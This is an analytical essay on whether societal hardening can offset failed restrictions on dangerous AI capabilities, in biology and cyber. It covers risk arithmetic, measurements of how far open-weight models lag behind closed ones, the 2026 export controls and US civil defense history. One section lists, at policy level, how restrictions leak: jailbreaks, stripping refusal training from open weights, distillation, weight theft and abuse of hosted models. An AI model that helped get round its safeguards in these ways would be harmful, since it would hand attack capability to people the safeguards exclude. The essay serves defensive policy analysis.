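# Can societal hardening substitute for failed restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities?

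## What would it mean for hardening to replace a restriction?

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are as useful to someone planning an attack as to a scientist or an engineer, so governments and AI companies try to restrict access to them. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, offer the most capable models only to customers they have checked, and guard the model files. Governments add export controls and reviews before release. All of these measures sometimes fail. Societal hardening reduces the damage an attack does, whether or not they fail, through protections such as shelters, respirators, stocks of medicine and well-built software. Several countries spent much of the twentieth century building such protection against bombs, fallout and disease. How far hardening could replace a failed restriction on AI depends partly on the facts and partly on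 what "replace" means.

### The terms

A *dual-use capability* is an ability of an AI system that serves both legitimate work and serious attacks. In biology, for example, troubleshooting a failed virology experiment helps a vaccine laboratory, and it would also help someone trying to grow a pathogen. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top-performing virologists on a test of that skill, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In computer security, the standard example is finding software flaws that the software's makers do not know about. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google agent called Big Sleep that finds such flaws for defenders, and notes that the same kind of tool can show an attacker where to break in.

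An *access restriction* is any measure that keeps a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) discusses "managed access" for AI tools that design biological molecules. Under managed access, developers control who may use a tool and how, commonly by keeping it on their own computers and letting users send it requests. In cybersecurity, a company might similarly offer its best model for finding software flaws only to security teams it has vetted.

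A *leak* happens when people the restriction was meant to exclude get the capability anyway. For example, someone may find a prompt that gets a model to answer questions about pathogens that it normally refuses. Or one company may withhold a model that can find software flaws, and a rival may then release an open-weight model that finds them about as well. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters.

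*Passive defense* means measures that reduce the damage an attack does without acting against the attacker. Examples include a nurse's respirator and a network divided into sealed compartments so that an intruder who takes over one machine cannot reach the rest. *Hardening* means building passive defense into a society before an attack comes. A hospital hardens when it fits its staff with respirators before an epidemic. Buying them in the third week would still provide passive defense, but it would not count as hardening. In cybersecurity, the American defense research agency DARPA is funding a project to translate old C code into Rust, a programming language that rules out a large class of memory errors. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every user of enterprise software to harden its defenses, ideally within months.

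### Changing the capability or changing the society

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, later revised) gives the most developed account of the choice. It traces harm from AI through five steps: someone develops a capability, the capability diffuses (becomes available to various users), someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Measures that act on development or diffusion are "capability-modifying", such as leaving a dangerous ability out of a model, training the model to refuse, or releasing it in stages. Measures that act later are "adaptation", which reduces the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

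Adaptation comes in three kinds, depending on which step towards harm it acts on. Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to automate spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to each victim. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile to attempt, as when a company keeps its staff's contact details off the web or a state prosecutes offenders. *Defence* lowers the chance that an attempt works, through staff training, warnings on suspect emails and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the harm from a successful theft. One of their suggestions is that a firm plant false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

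Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation mostly because restrictions are weak. Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, so governments would have to supervise a growing number of developers. Small teams can strip the safeguards from a model if they have its parameters. Restrictions also block good uses, since refusing to discuss virology also keeps a model from helping students and doctors. The paper calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to restrictions and does not conclude that society can drop them. It compares restrictions to cutting carbon emissions and adaptation to building flood defenses.

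Bernardi's plain-language companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds the example of cars. Road deaths began to fall from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising, because of crumple zones, seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed habits about drinking and driving. The example is encouraging, but speed limits restrict what drivers may do with a dangerous machine, so the fall in deaths cannot be credited only to passive defenses such as seat belts. The comparison is also limited because, unlike in road accidents, an attacker can deliberately look for the people and machines that a hardening program has missed.

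"Adaptation" is also wider than hardening. Most of what a civil defense planner would recognize falls under two of its three divisions, defence and remedy. The third, avoidance, is mostly not passive defense. It consists largely of keeping resources from attackers and threatening them with punishment, which the paper links in a footnote to the military idea of deterrence.

### Where the line runs

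DNA synthesis screening shows why the difference matters. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier that screens checks the customer's identity and compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. Screening doesn't require changing an AI model, so writers on AI tend to classify it as a societal measure. Bernardi and colleagues' scheme would count it as avoidance, because it limits access to a key resource. Bengio and colleagues list it among measures that help a society "resist" a shock. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to score how well countries could withstand AI-related attacks, puts it under "adaptive capacity".

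A better test of whether a measure can substitute for a restriction is whether it still helps once the attacker has everything he needs. A respirator would still filter the air, but screening would no longer help, because it works only by keeping the material from him. Screening is therefore an access restriction applied at a later stage, and it can fail as other restrictions do.

Classifying DNA screening as a restriction changes how one reads the best-known forecast in the field. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, developers kept model weights closed and guarded against jailbreaks, and the law required suppliers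 to screen DNA orders. Because all of these measures are restrictions, the forecast supports the view that good restrictions on AI models and DNA orders would prevent most of the added risk. The fall would be partial evidence for hardening only if screening counted as adaptation.

A patched server is an easier case. The patch closes a vulnerability, which stays closed regardless of who attacks or which model they use. This is passive defense, but it protects only the servers where the patch is installed. Most of a vendor's customers can remain exposed for months after it publishes a fix, which is why Gandhi and colleagues propose patch adoption rates as an indicator of a country's capacity to cope.

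A stockpile of vaccine or medicine is passive defense only if the doses reach people in time. *Estimation of Time Period for Effective Human Inhalational Anthrax Treatment* describes the steps for delivering the anthrax antitoxins in the American national stockpile. Someone has to recognize the attack, then officials have to ship the drug to the affected states, and the states have to send it on to the hospitals treating patients. The toxin does damage throughout this process, so if any stage takes too long, the stockpile provides no defense.

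### How much hardening a leak demands

An illustration with invented inputs gives a sense of scale. It starts from a product:

expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × loss per success

Risk analysts already use this form. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the same three terms for catastrophic terrorism.

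Suppose expected harm is 1 in a year when the restriction holds, and a leak multiplies the number of successful attacks by *k*, because more people try or more of them succeed. If the loss per success stays the same, expected harm rises to *k*. If hardening then removes a share *r* of that harm, *k* × (1 − *r*) remains. This equals the old level when *r* = 1 − 1/*k*.

| Successful attacks multiply by | Share of harm that hardening must remove |
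|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 7 | 86% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

The last step in the table, from 90% to 99%, adds only nine percentage points but means cutting the harm that gets through by a further factor of ten.

For biology, published estimates put *k* in the middle of the table. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered AI systems that could coach an additional tenth of science and engineering graduates through synthesizing a virus as complex as influenza, and could help plan an attack. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, about sevenfold. His 90% range for the higher figure is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%. The median estimates from eleven reviewers rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The highest median in the Forecasting Research Institute's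 survey, 1.5%, is five times the survey's baseline.

These ratios compare a world with the AI capability to a world without it. If a restriction was already leaking, its complete failure makes a smaller difference. *k* is also not the same as the improvement in an attacker's skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a trial found that AI made people five times better at laboratory work, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Skill is one of several obstacles, and most people who could overcome it don't want to cause an outbreak.

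Cybercrime is very different because so much of it already happens. Anterola and colleagues estimate that it causes about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide without AI. They calculate that a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add less than $1 billion a year only if its effective exposure were below about 1.5% of what open public access would give. That implies roughly $67 billion a year in added harm under public access. A leak from tight control to public access would therefore multiply the added harm by 67 but raise total cybercrime damage by only about 13%, which hardening could offset by removing some 12% of the new total. They describe their inputs as illustrative priors, so the dollar figures are only illustrative too, but the two ratios would still contrast with different inputs. Keeping total cybercrime losses level is a modest task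 for a country, but one that worries about a rare attack on its power grid has to compute *k* for that attack, where the baseline may be close to zero.

The product also assumes that the loss per successful attack stays the same, but AI may raise that too. Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, success rates and damage all contributed to the increase in risk, in proportions that varied by scenario. They warn against using their exact numbers for decisions. If a leak brings ten times as many successful attacks and each does twice the damage, total losses rise 20-fold, and hardening must remove 95% of them to return to the original level.

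### What a good program removes

Suppose a government has a well-run respirator program that covers 90% of the people who would need protection. Its *readiness*, the share of the equipment that would work if people needed it today, is 80%. The rest has perished straps or expired filters, or is locked away and inaccessible. A working respirator prevents 90% of the harm to its wearer, so the program removes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the total harm. Because about 35% remains, the program can offset a leak that multiplies successful attacks by about 2.8. If a leak multiplied them by ten, expected harm would be about three and a half times its original level, even with the program in place.

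Coverage, readiness and effectiveness are each respectable, but together they fall well short. Better equipment would hardly help, because even with a perfect respirator the program would remove only 72% of the harm, enough to offset a 3.6-fold leak. To offset a tenfold leak, each of the three inputs would have to reach about 96.5%, and to offset a hundredfold leak, about 99.7%.

The inputs are invented because hardly any measured ones exist. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI-related risks. Public health has used the same multiplication for decades. *Coverage and Awareness of and Compliance with Mass Drug Administration*, a study of a campaign against a parasitic worm disease in one district of West Bengal, found that distributors gave the drug to 48.76% of the population. Some recipients never swallowed it, so effective coverage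 was only 34.16%, far below the 85% or more needed to stop transmission. Malaria researchers call this kind of loss "effectiveness decay", and *malERA*, a research agenda for eliminating malaria, describes some loss at almost every level of a health system.

People may not use the protection they receive, even after a deliberate attack. In *Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax*, Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro and colleagues (2002) followed people who were prescribed 60 days of antibiotics after exposure to the 2001 anthrax letters. Overall adherence was 44%, ranging from 21% at a New York postal facility to 64% at the Brentwood facility in Washington. If the worked example had a fourth factor of 44%, the program would remove only 29% of the harm and offset a leak of 1.4 times. That estimate is too low, since an unfinished course of antibiotics may still protect, but it shows how much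 one more weak step can reduce the program's effect.

Adding a second program reduces the harm further. If it is as good as the first and fails independently, about 12% of the harm gets through both, and the pair offsets an eightfold leak. But the respirator and vaccination programs are likely to miss the same tenth of the population, people who are remote or distrustful. If they miss exactly the same people, 17% of the harm gets through, and the pair offsets a leak of less than sixfold.

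An intelligent attacker will concentrate on the unprotected, so the arithmetic, which spreads attacks evenly, overstates the benefit of hardening. If the unprotected tenth suffers a fifth of the attacks, the single program's offset drops from 2.8 to about 2.4. With a contagious disease, the arithmetic can greatly understate the benefit, because each person who escapes infection also spares everyone he would have infected, and protection that is good enough to stop the spread prevents all of that harm. Hardening might also discourage some attempts, which would lower the first term of the product.

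### Three claims under one word

People who say hardening can "substitute" for restrictions may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

*Full substitution* means that hardening alone keeps expected harm as low as the restriction did. The respirator program is enough for this after a twofold leak, but not after a fivefold one. Anyone who wants to abolish a restriction because society has hardened needs to show full substitution, which requires estimates of both *k* and the quality of the defenses.

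*Partial substitution* means that hardening prevents some of the harm that the restriction would have prevented. After a tenfold leak, expected harm is 3.5 with the program and 10 without it, so the program cancels 72% of the increase. That could justify loosening a restriction that blocks much valuable research, if the benefits outweigh the harm that hardening doesn't prevent. But the restriction would not be redundant. With the program in place and no leak, expected harm would be 0.35, so a restriction that held would still cut harm by nine-tenths, the same proportion as without hardening, though the absolute reduction would be smaller.

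Restriction and hardening can also be called *complements*. Loosely, this means that a prudent government uses both. Strictly, it means that each makes the other more effective. The simple product doesn't support the strict claim, because each additional point of hardening prevents more harm when the leak is worse, which is how substitutes behave. But the two can be complements in the strict sense once time is taken into account. A restriction that delays a capability's spread gives defenders an adaptation buffer, the interval between the capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability, which they can use to install patches or stockpile supplies.

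American policy already combines restriction with hardening. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day government review before developers deploy their most capable models, and told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and decides which to fix first. Suppose a delay of this kind lets operators raise the share of patched machines from 50% to 80%, and the patches work. The exposed share then falls from 50% to 20%, so hardening can offset a fivefold leak instead of a twofold one. A restriction can therefore be worth imposing even if everyone expects it to leak, provided defenders use the delay.

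## How do restrictions on AI leak, and how much time do they leave?

A delay helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for them to put defenses in place. How long it lasts depends on how the capability leaks, which can take months or happen immediately.

### The routes out

Researchers have measured the publication of comparable weights far better than any other route by which restrictions leak. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, so customers can send requests but never hold the weights. Some months later another developer, lately most often a Chinese one, publishes an open-weight model that does about as well. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor use, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model.

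Anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its training to refuse, and some models refuse little to begin with. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai published on June 16, 2026. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that had it develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws). The results are similar in biology, where SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all of the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

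A developer can also copy a model without seeing its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the United States has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Distillation makes comparable weights appear sooner because the copier skips some of the original developer's expensive experiments. But the copy may be weaker in some areas than others. A model that refuses to write exploits provides no examples of them, which may help explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is comparatively weak at exploits.

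Stealing the weights gives the thief the newest model immediately, without the company's monitoring, and the company may not notice. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 distinct ways to attempt such a theft. States are the most likely to succeed, but they would also have good reason to keep a stolen model to themselves, so a theft wouldn't necessarily give criminals or terrorists the capability.

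Finally, an attacker can abuse a closed model through the company's own service. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the fall of 2025. In such cases the company keeps some control, because it can spot the abuse, close the accounts and improve its safeguards.

A restriction delays each attacker only until they can get around it by the fastest route open to them. A skilled group that can get past a hosted model's safeguards doesn't have to wait, but a less skilled one may have to wait until somebody publishes a model's weights.

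### Why last year's frontier gets cheap

Training the world's best model has tended to cost more each year, while matching the previous year's best has become cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explained how both trends can occur together. Cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the cost of any given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. They also let every developer get better performance from its existing budget. The developers with the largest budgets therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and others follow as the cost falls.

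If a capability first costs *C* to train and the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, a developer with budget *B* can afford it after log(*C*/*B*) ÷ log(*f*) years. Suppose the first cost is $1 billion and falls tenfold each year. A developer with $10 million then waits two years, and one with $100,000 waits four. Attackers rarely have to wait that long, because once a single well-funded developer publishes a model's weights, they only have to pay to run it.

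That cost is falling too. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a fixed benchmark score had dropped about tenfold in a year. The score was a modest 35%, while the best model on the list scored 52%. The research institute Epoch AI found something similar nearer the frontier. According to a 2025 summary in its *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less.

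In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". Knowing who is building the most powerful AI is a frontier target, which a government can meet by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. Keeping novices from getting help with smallpox is a fixed-capability target, which gets harder to meet because ever more people can reach that level of ability while it stays just as dangerous. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

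Toner concludes that an indefinite restriction would be invasive and ineffective, and that a government should expect to gain only some time to adapt, an "adaptation buffer". She counts the buffer from the moment defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Limited restrictions lengthen it by delaying its end, and better tests and forecasts lengthen it by making it start earlier, possibly before the capability exists. She bases her case for putting resilience first on this reasoning.

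The buffer could also end early. Toner worries that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Goemans and colleagues give examples of older or smaller models catching up without new training. In one, a four-billion-parameter model using a new method that applies more computing power to each answer performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini.

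### How far behind are the open models?

An open-weight model's lag is usually measured as the number of months between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored about as well. The result depends heavily on the test. For GLM-5.2, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, based on a general index of difficult benchmarks. UK AISI and CAISI ran their own tests.

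| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks, UK AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Cyber benchmarks, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| General benchmarks, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Simulated network attacks, UK AISI | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

UK AISI's 70 short tasks range from problems a data analyst might solve to problems for people with ten years of security experience. The simulated attacks are much longer. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines on a corporate network and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a stalled model lacks hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task.

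Overall estimates across several models vary just as widely. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, offers a likely reason for part of the spread. It measured how long open models took to reach score thresholds on 17 benchmarks after the first closed model did. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open models are probably training on the public questions or very similar material, so public scores overstate their models' abilities.

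UK AISI's combined estimate is that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Lyptus Research rated models by how long a human would need for the tasks they can do and found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the frontier.

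*SoK* (2026), a November survey of how well language models find and fix software flaws, gives the longest estimates. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models lagged by about eight months. In finding and confirming flaws largely autonomously, they reached a capable level about ten months after the first system did, and an expert level about a year after the first. These intervals start with the first system of any kind, including ones the public couldn't use, which may be why they are longer than those that start at a public release.

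It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI saw it narrow for cyber, while the LessWrong analysis found that the general gap had been growing since January 2025.

Biology has no comparable measurement. SecureBio mentions a lead of around four months for closed models, but that figure is for general capability, and UK AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other fields. The closest thing to direct evidence suggests a very short lag. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human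 experts. Toner had judged that the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun, citing an OpenAI document from early 2025 that put its models "on the cusp" of giving such help. If she was right, much of that buffer may have passed within months. But a test can't measure a lag well when all the leading models score about the same, and a model that answers questions well may not be able to coach someone through laboratory work.

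Restrictions on specialized biology software leak in much the same way. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and the complexes they form. It had an open competitor, Boltz-1, within six months, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025–2026*.

### Why attackers may wait longer than the benchmarks suggest, or less

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of the benefits and drawbacks of publishing weights, distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse: the lag between releases, the time a particular attacker needs to find an adequate substitute through any channel, and the attack itself, which may come much later or never. Nearly all the published numbers measure only the lag between releases.

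An attacker may wait less because he needs only the capability his plan requires, which may be below the frontier. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Testers may also miss some of what a model can do. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Such effort can matter a great deal. In the Lyptus tests, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 10.5 hours instead of 3.1 when its token limit was five times as large.

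However, a model can have a good average score and still lack the most important skill. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 32% on a test of exploit development, clearly above GLM-5.2's 24%. But the most serious result on that test is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models averaged 20. In the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder.

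Estimates of the lag between closed and open models measure how long open models took to match older closed ones, but defenders want to know when an open model will match today's best closed one. UK AISI cautions that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict when, or whether, open models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

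### What the restrictions of 2026 achieved

A restriction fails outright against someone who gets the capability as soon as they would have without the restriction. If they get it later, even if only by weeks, the restriction has delayed them. The same restriction may fail outright against some people and delay others.

The most drastic restriction of the year came on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order took the form of a letter to a single company, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls it the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order shut the two newest models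 down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the department authorized access for some trusted partners by the end of June and that the models returned on July 1.

The value of those 19 days depends on whether other models could already do what worried the government. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports Anthropic's argument that less capable models could. If so, the order failed outright. The company had an obvious interest in saying this, but CAISI's scores partly support it. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on one cyber benchmark, 70.5% to 65.6%, and lost on exploit development, 40.7% to 57.2%. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to control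 other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, while the order was in force. For the most advanced exploit work, the order may have gained up to 19 days, but it also took the models away from defenders.

Staged release is less restrictive and can last longer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* notes that OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, only to vetted partners. Lawfare's October article reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The intervals in *SoK* suggest how much time staging might provide. At the expert level, the first public system came about nine months after the first system of any kind, though not all of that delay was deliberate withholding. Open weights followed about three months later. Most of the buffer therefore seems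 to fall before public release, when only people with early access can use the extra time.

Restrictions can slow defenders as well as attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during which commercial models refused to analyze material from the live attack and the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The White House's voluntary framework, the main American review process this year, reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

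A chip rule that took effect on November 19 might slow that route. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, unnamed sources told The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If the gap goes from six months to twelve, the average wait for Moonshot's next model rises from three months to six. The buffer would grow by those three months only if every other developer of open models also slowed down. The rule also can't affect anyone who runs weights already in circulation. Toner says chip controls in general can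 limit who builds a giant cluster but can't limit who sets up eight processors in a basement.

### The months a defender can plan on

The 2026 measurements for cyberattacks support a delay of four to twelve months between when a capability first appears and when open-weight models have it. Four months is the safer deadline for work that has to be finished, because the longer estimates partly count time before most defenders hear of a capability or can use it. It is prudent to assume no delay for groups that can steal a model or abuse a hosted one. Nobody has measured the delay for biology. Four months is a guess based on general capability, and defenders should assume that the delay has already passed for the laboratory troubleshooting that OpenAI tested in 2025.

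The cyber range would change most once we know when an open-weight model matches the April 2026 jump. A match by December 2026 would mean a lag of about eight months, and one in the summer of 2027 would mean a lag of more than a year. In biology, a trial that gave novices open and closed models for the same laboratory tasks could replace the guess with a measurement. Chinese developers' releases during 2027 will show whether the chip rule slows them. Incident reports that identify the model an attacker used would begin to show how long real attackers wait. If a frontier model's weights were stolen and then spread publicly, there would be no buffer for that model.

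## What did American and Soviet civil defense cost, and what became of it?

A country with four months' notice of a new danger has to rely mostly on protection it has already built. The United States and the Soviet Union both built such protection against nuclear attack. There are detailed public records of the American program's budgets, supplies and inspections, but outsiders had to estimate the size of the Soviet program. Congress seldom approved the full amount requested for the American program, and by the late 1970s much of what the program had bought was rancid, missing or out of date.

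### From shelters to evacuation and back

President Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950, during the Korean War and sixteen months after the first Soviet atomic test. The agency first asked for $403 million, including $250 million to begin a national system of shelters, but Congress granted only $31.75 million. *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1986), a history by a federal civil defense planner, gives several reasons. The fear of a wider war had eased, and the appropriations committees thought shelters were the responsibility of states and cities. Agency officials also couldn't say what the $250 million would buy or how many lives it would save. Their director had guessed that complete protection would cost $300 billion, and opponents then treated that figure as the cost of merely adequate protection.

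At the time, "shelter" meant protection from blast and heat, which seemed hopeless against a hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union tested one in 1953, the next director, Val Peterson, decided that a nuclear attack would doom the cities and that the only option was to evacuate them. Then, in March 1954, the American BRAVO test showed that a hydrogen bomb exploding near the ground could spread deadly radioactive dust over thousands of square miles. People who fled the cities might be in the open when it fell. The Eisenhower administration still kept its evacuation policy through 1955. One plan was to dig trenches along the highways during the evacuation and cover them with tarpaper.

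Fallout is easier to survive than blast. Enough concrete or earth will stop most of its radiation, which fades to about 10% of its initial strength in seven hours and 1% in two days, according to the Office of Civil Defense's *Department of Defense Fallout Shelter Program* (1963). Someone outside the blast area could therefore survive by spending up to two weeks in a suitable basement. Peterson's agency reversed itself and proposed a shelter system costing $32 billion. Eisenhower appointed a panel, usually called the Gaither committee, to study the idea, and in 1957 it recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters. Eisenhower declined because he wanted a balanced budget and calmer relations with Moscow.

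President Kennedy adopted a much cheaper version. The government would survey existing buildings for space that already gave enough protection, mark it with signs and stock it with food and water. He asked for $207.6 million in 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and Congress approved a civil defense request in full for the first time since the Second World War.

By 1963 the estimated cost of fallout protection for everyone was $2.35 billion, less than a tenth of the Gaither figure. The Office of Civil Defense, which Kennedy had created in the Pentagon, attributed the saving to the use of ordinary buildings. Many more of those buildings qualified as shelters because the government had lowered the minimum protection factor, which is the radiation outside a shelter divided by the radiation inside. *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971), a review by Congress's auditor,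 the General Accounting Office, records that the federal minimum fell from 5,000 in the mid-1950s to 1,000 in 1959, 100 in 1960 and 40 in 1962.

The lower standard was defensible because, in one hypothetical attack, a protection factor of 15 gave about 86% of the benefit of a factor of 40. Of the people who survived the explosions, 46% would also survive the fallout without shelter, 90% with a factor of 15, and 97% with a factor of 40. GAO urged the office to stock the best space each town had, even if it fell short of the standard, because many rural and suburban places would probably never have enough space that met it.

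The government returned to evacuation in the 1970s, now calling it "crisis relocation". Missiles had cut the warning time once an attack began to about 15 minutes, too little to empty a city, but planners now assumed that days of rising tension would come first. In about 25 years the government had gone from blast shelters to evacuation, then to fallout shelters, and back to evacuation.

### What Congress paid for

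The table compares selected budget requests with what Congress granted. The figures for the 1960s come from GAO's review, and those for the 1980s from GAO's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984).

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Granted ($ million) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 403 | 32 | 8% |
| 1962 | 208 | 208 | 100% |
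| 1963 | 757 | 128 | 17% |
| 1965 | 358 | 105 | 29% |
| 1969 | 77 | 61 | 79% |
| 1983 | 252 | 148 | 59% |
| 1984 | 254 | 169 | 67% |

Congress granted the 1962 request in full during the Berlin crisis but lost interest once the crisis passed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived some of that interest, and in 1963 a mostly skeptical House subcommittee held long hearings and came to support the program. The House then passed a bill, H.R. 8200, that would have let the government pay schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions to add public shelter space.

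The bill died in the Senate in March 1964. Senator Henry Jackson, whose subcommittee was considering it, wanted a clear sign that President Johnson supported it. Stewart Pittman, the head of the Office of Civil Defense, had asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to get a note from the president. On the day of the meeting, Pittman was still telephoning the White House from outside the hearing room, and the last promised call back never came. Jackson deferred the bill, and Pittman resigned a few days later.

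After that the administration asked for less each year, from $358 million in Johnson's first year to about $77 million in his last. So Congress granted a higher share in 1969 because the request was smaller, not because support had grown. A Pentagon official told GAO that years of cuts had led the executive branch to ask for less. Under Nixon the budget stayed near $80 million a year while inflation reduced what it could buy. Blanchard records that Congress granted $87 million for fiscal year 1977, which was more than the $76 million the Ford administration had requested but 6% less than the year before, after inflation.

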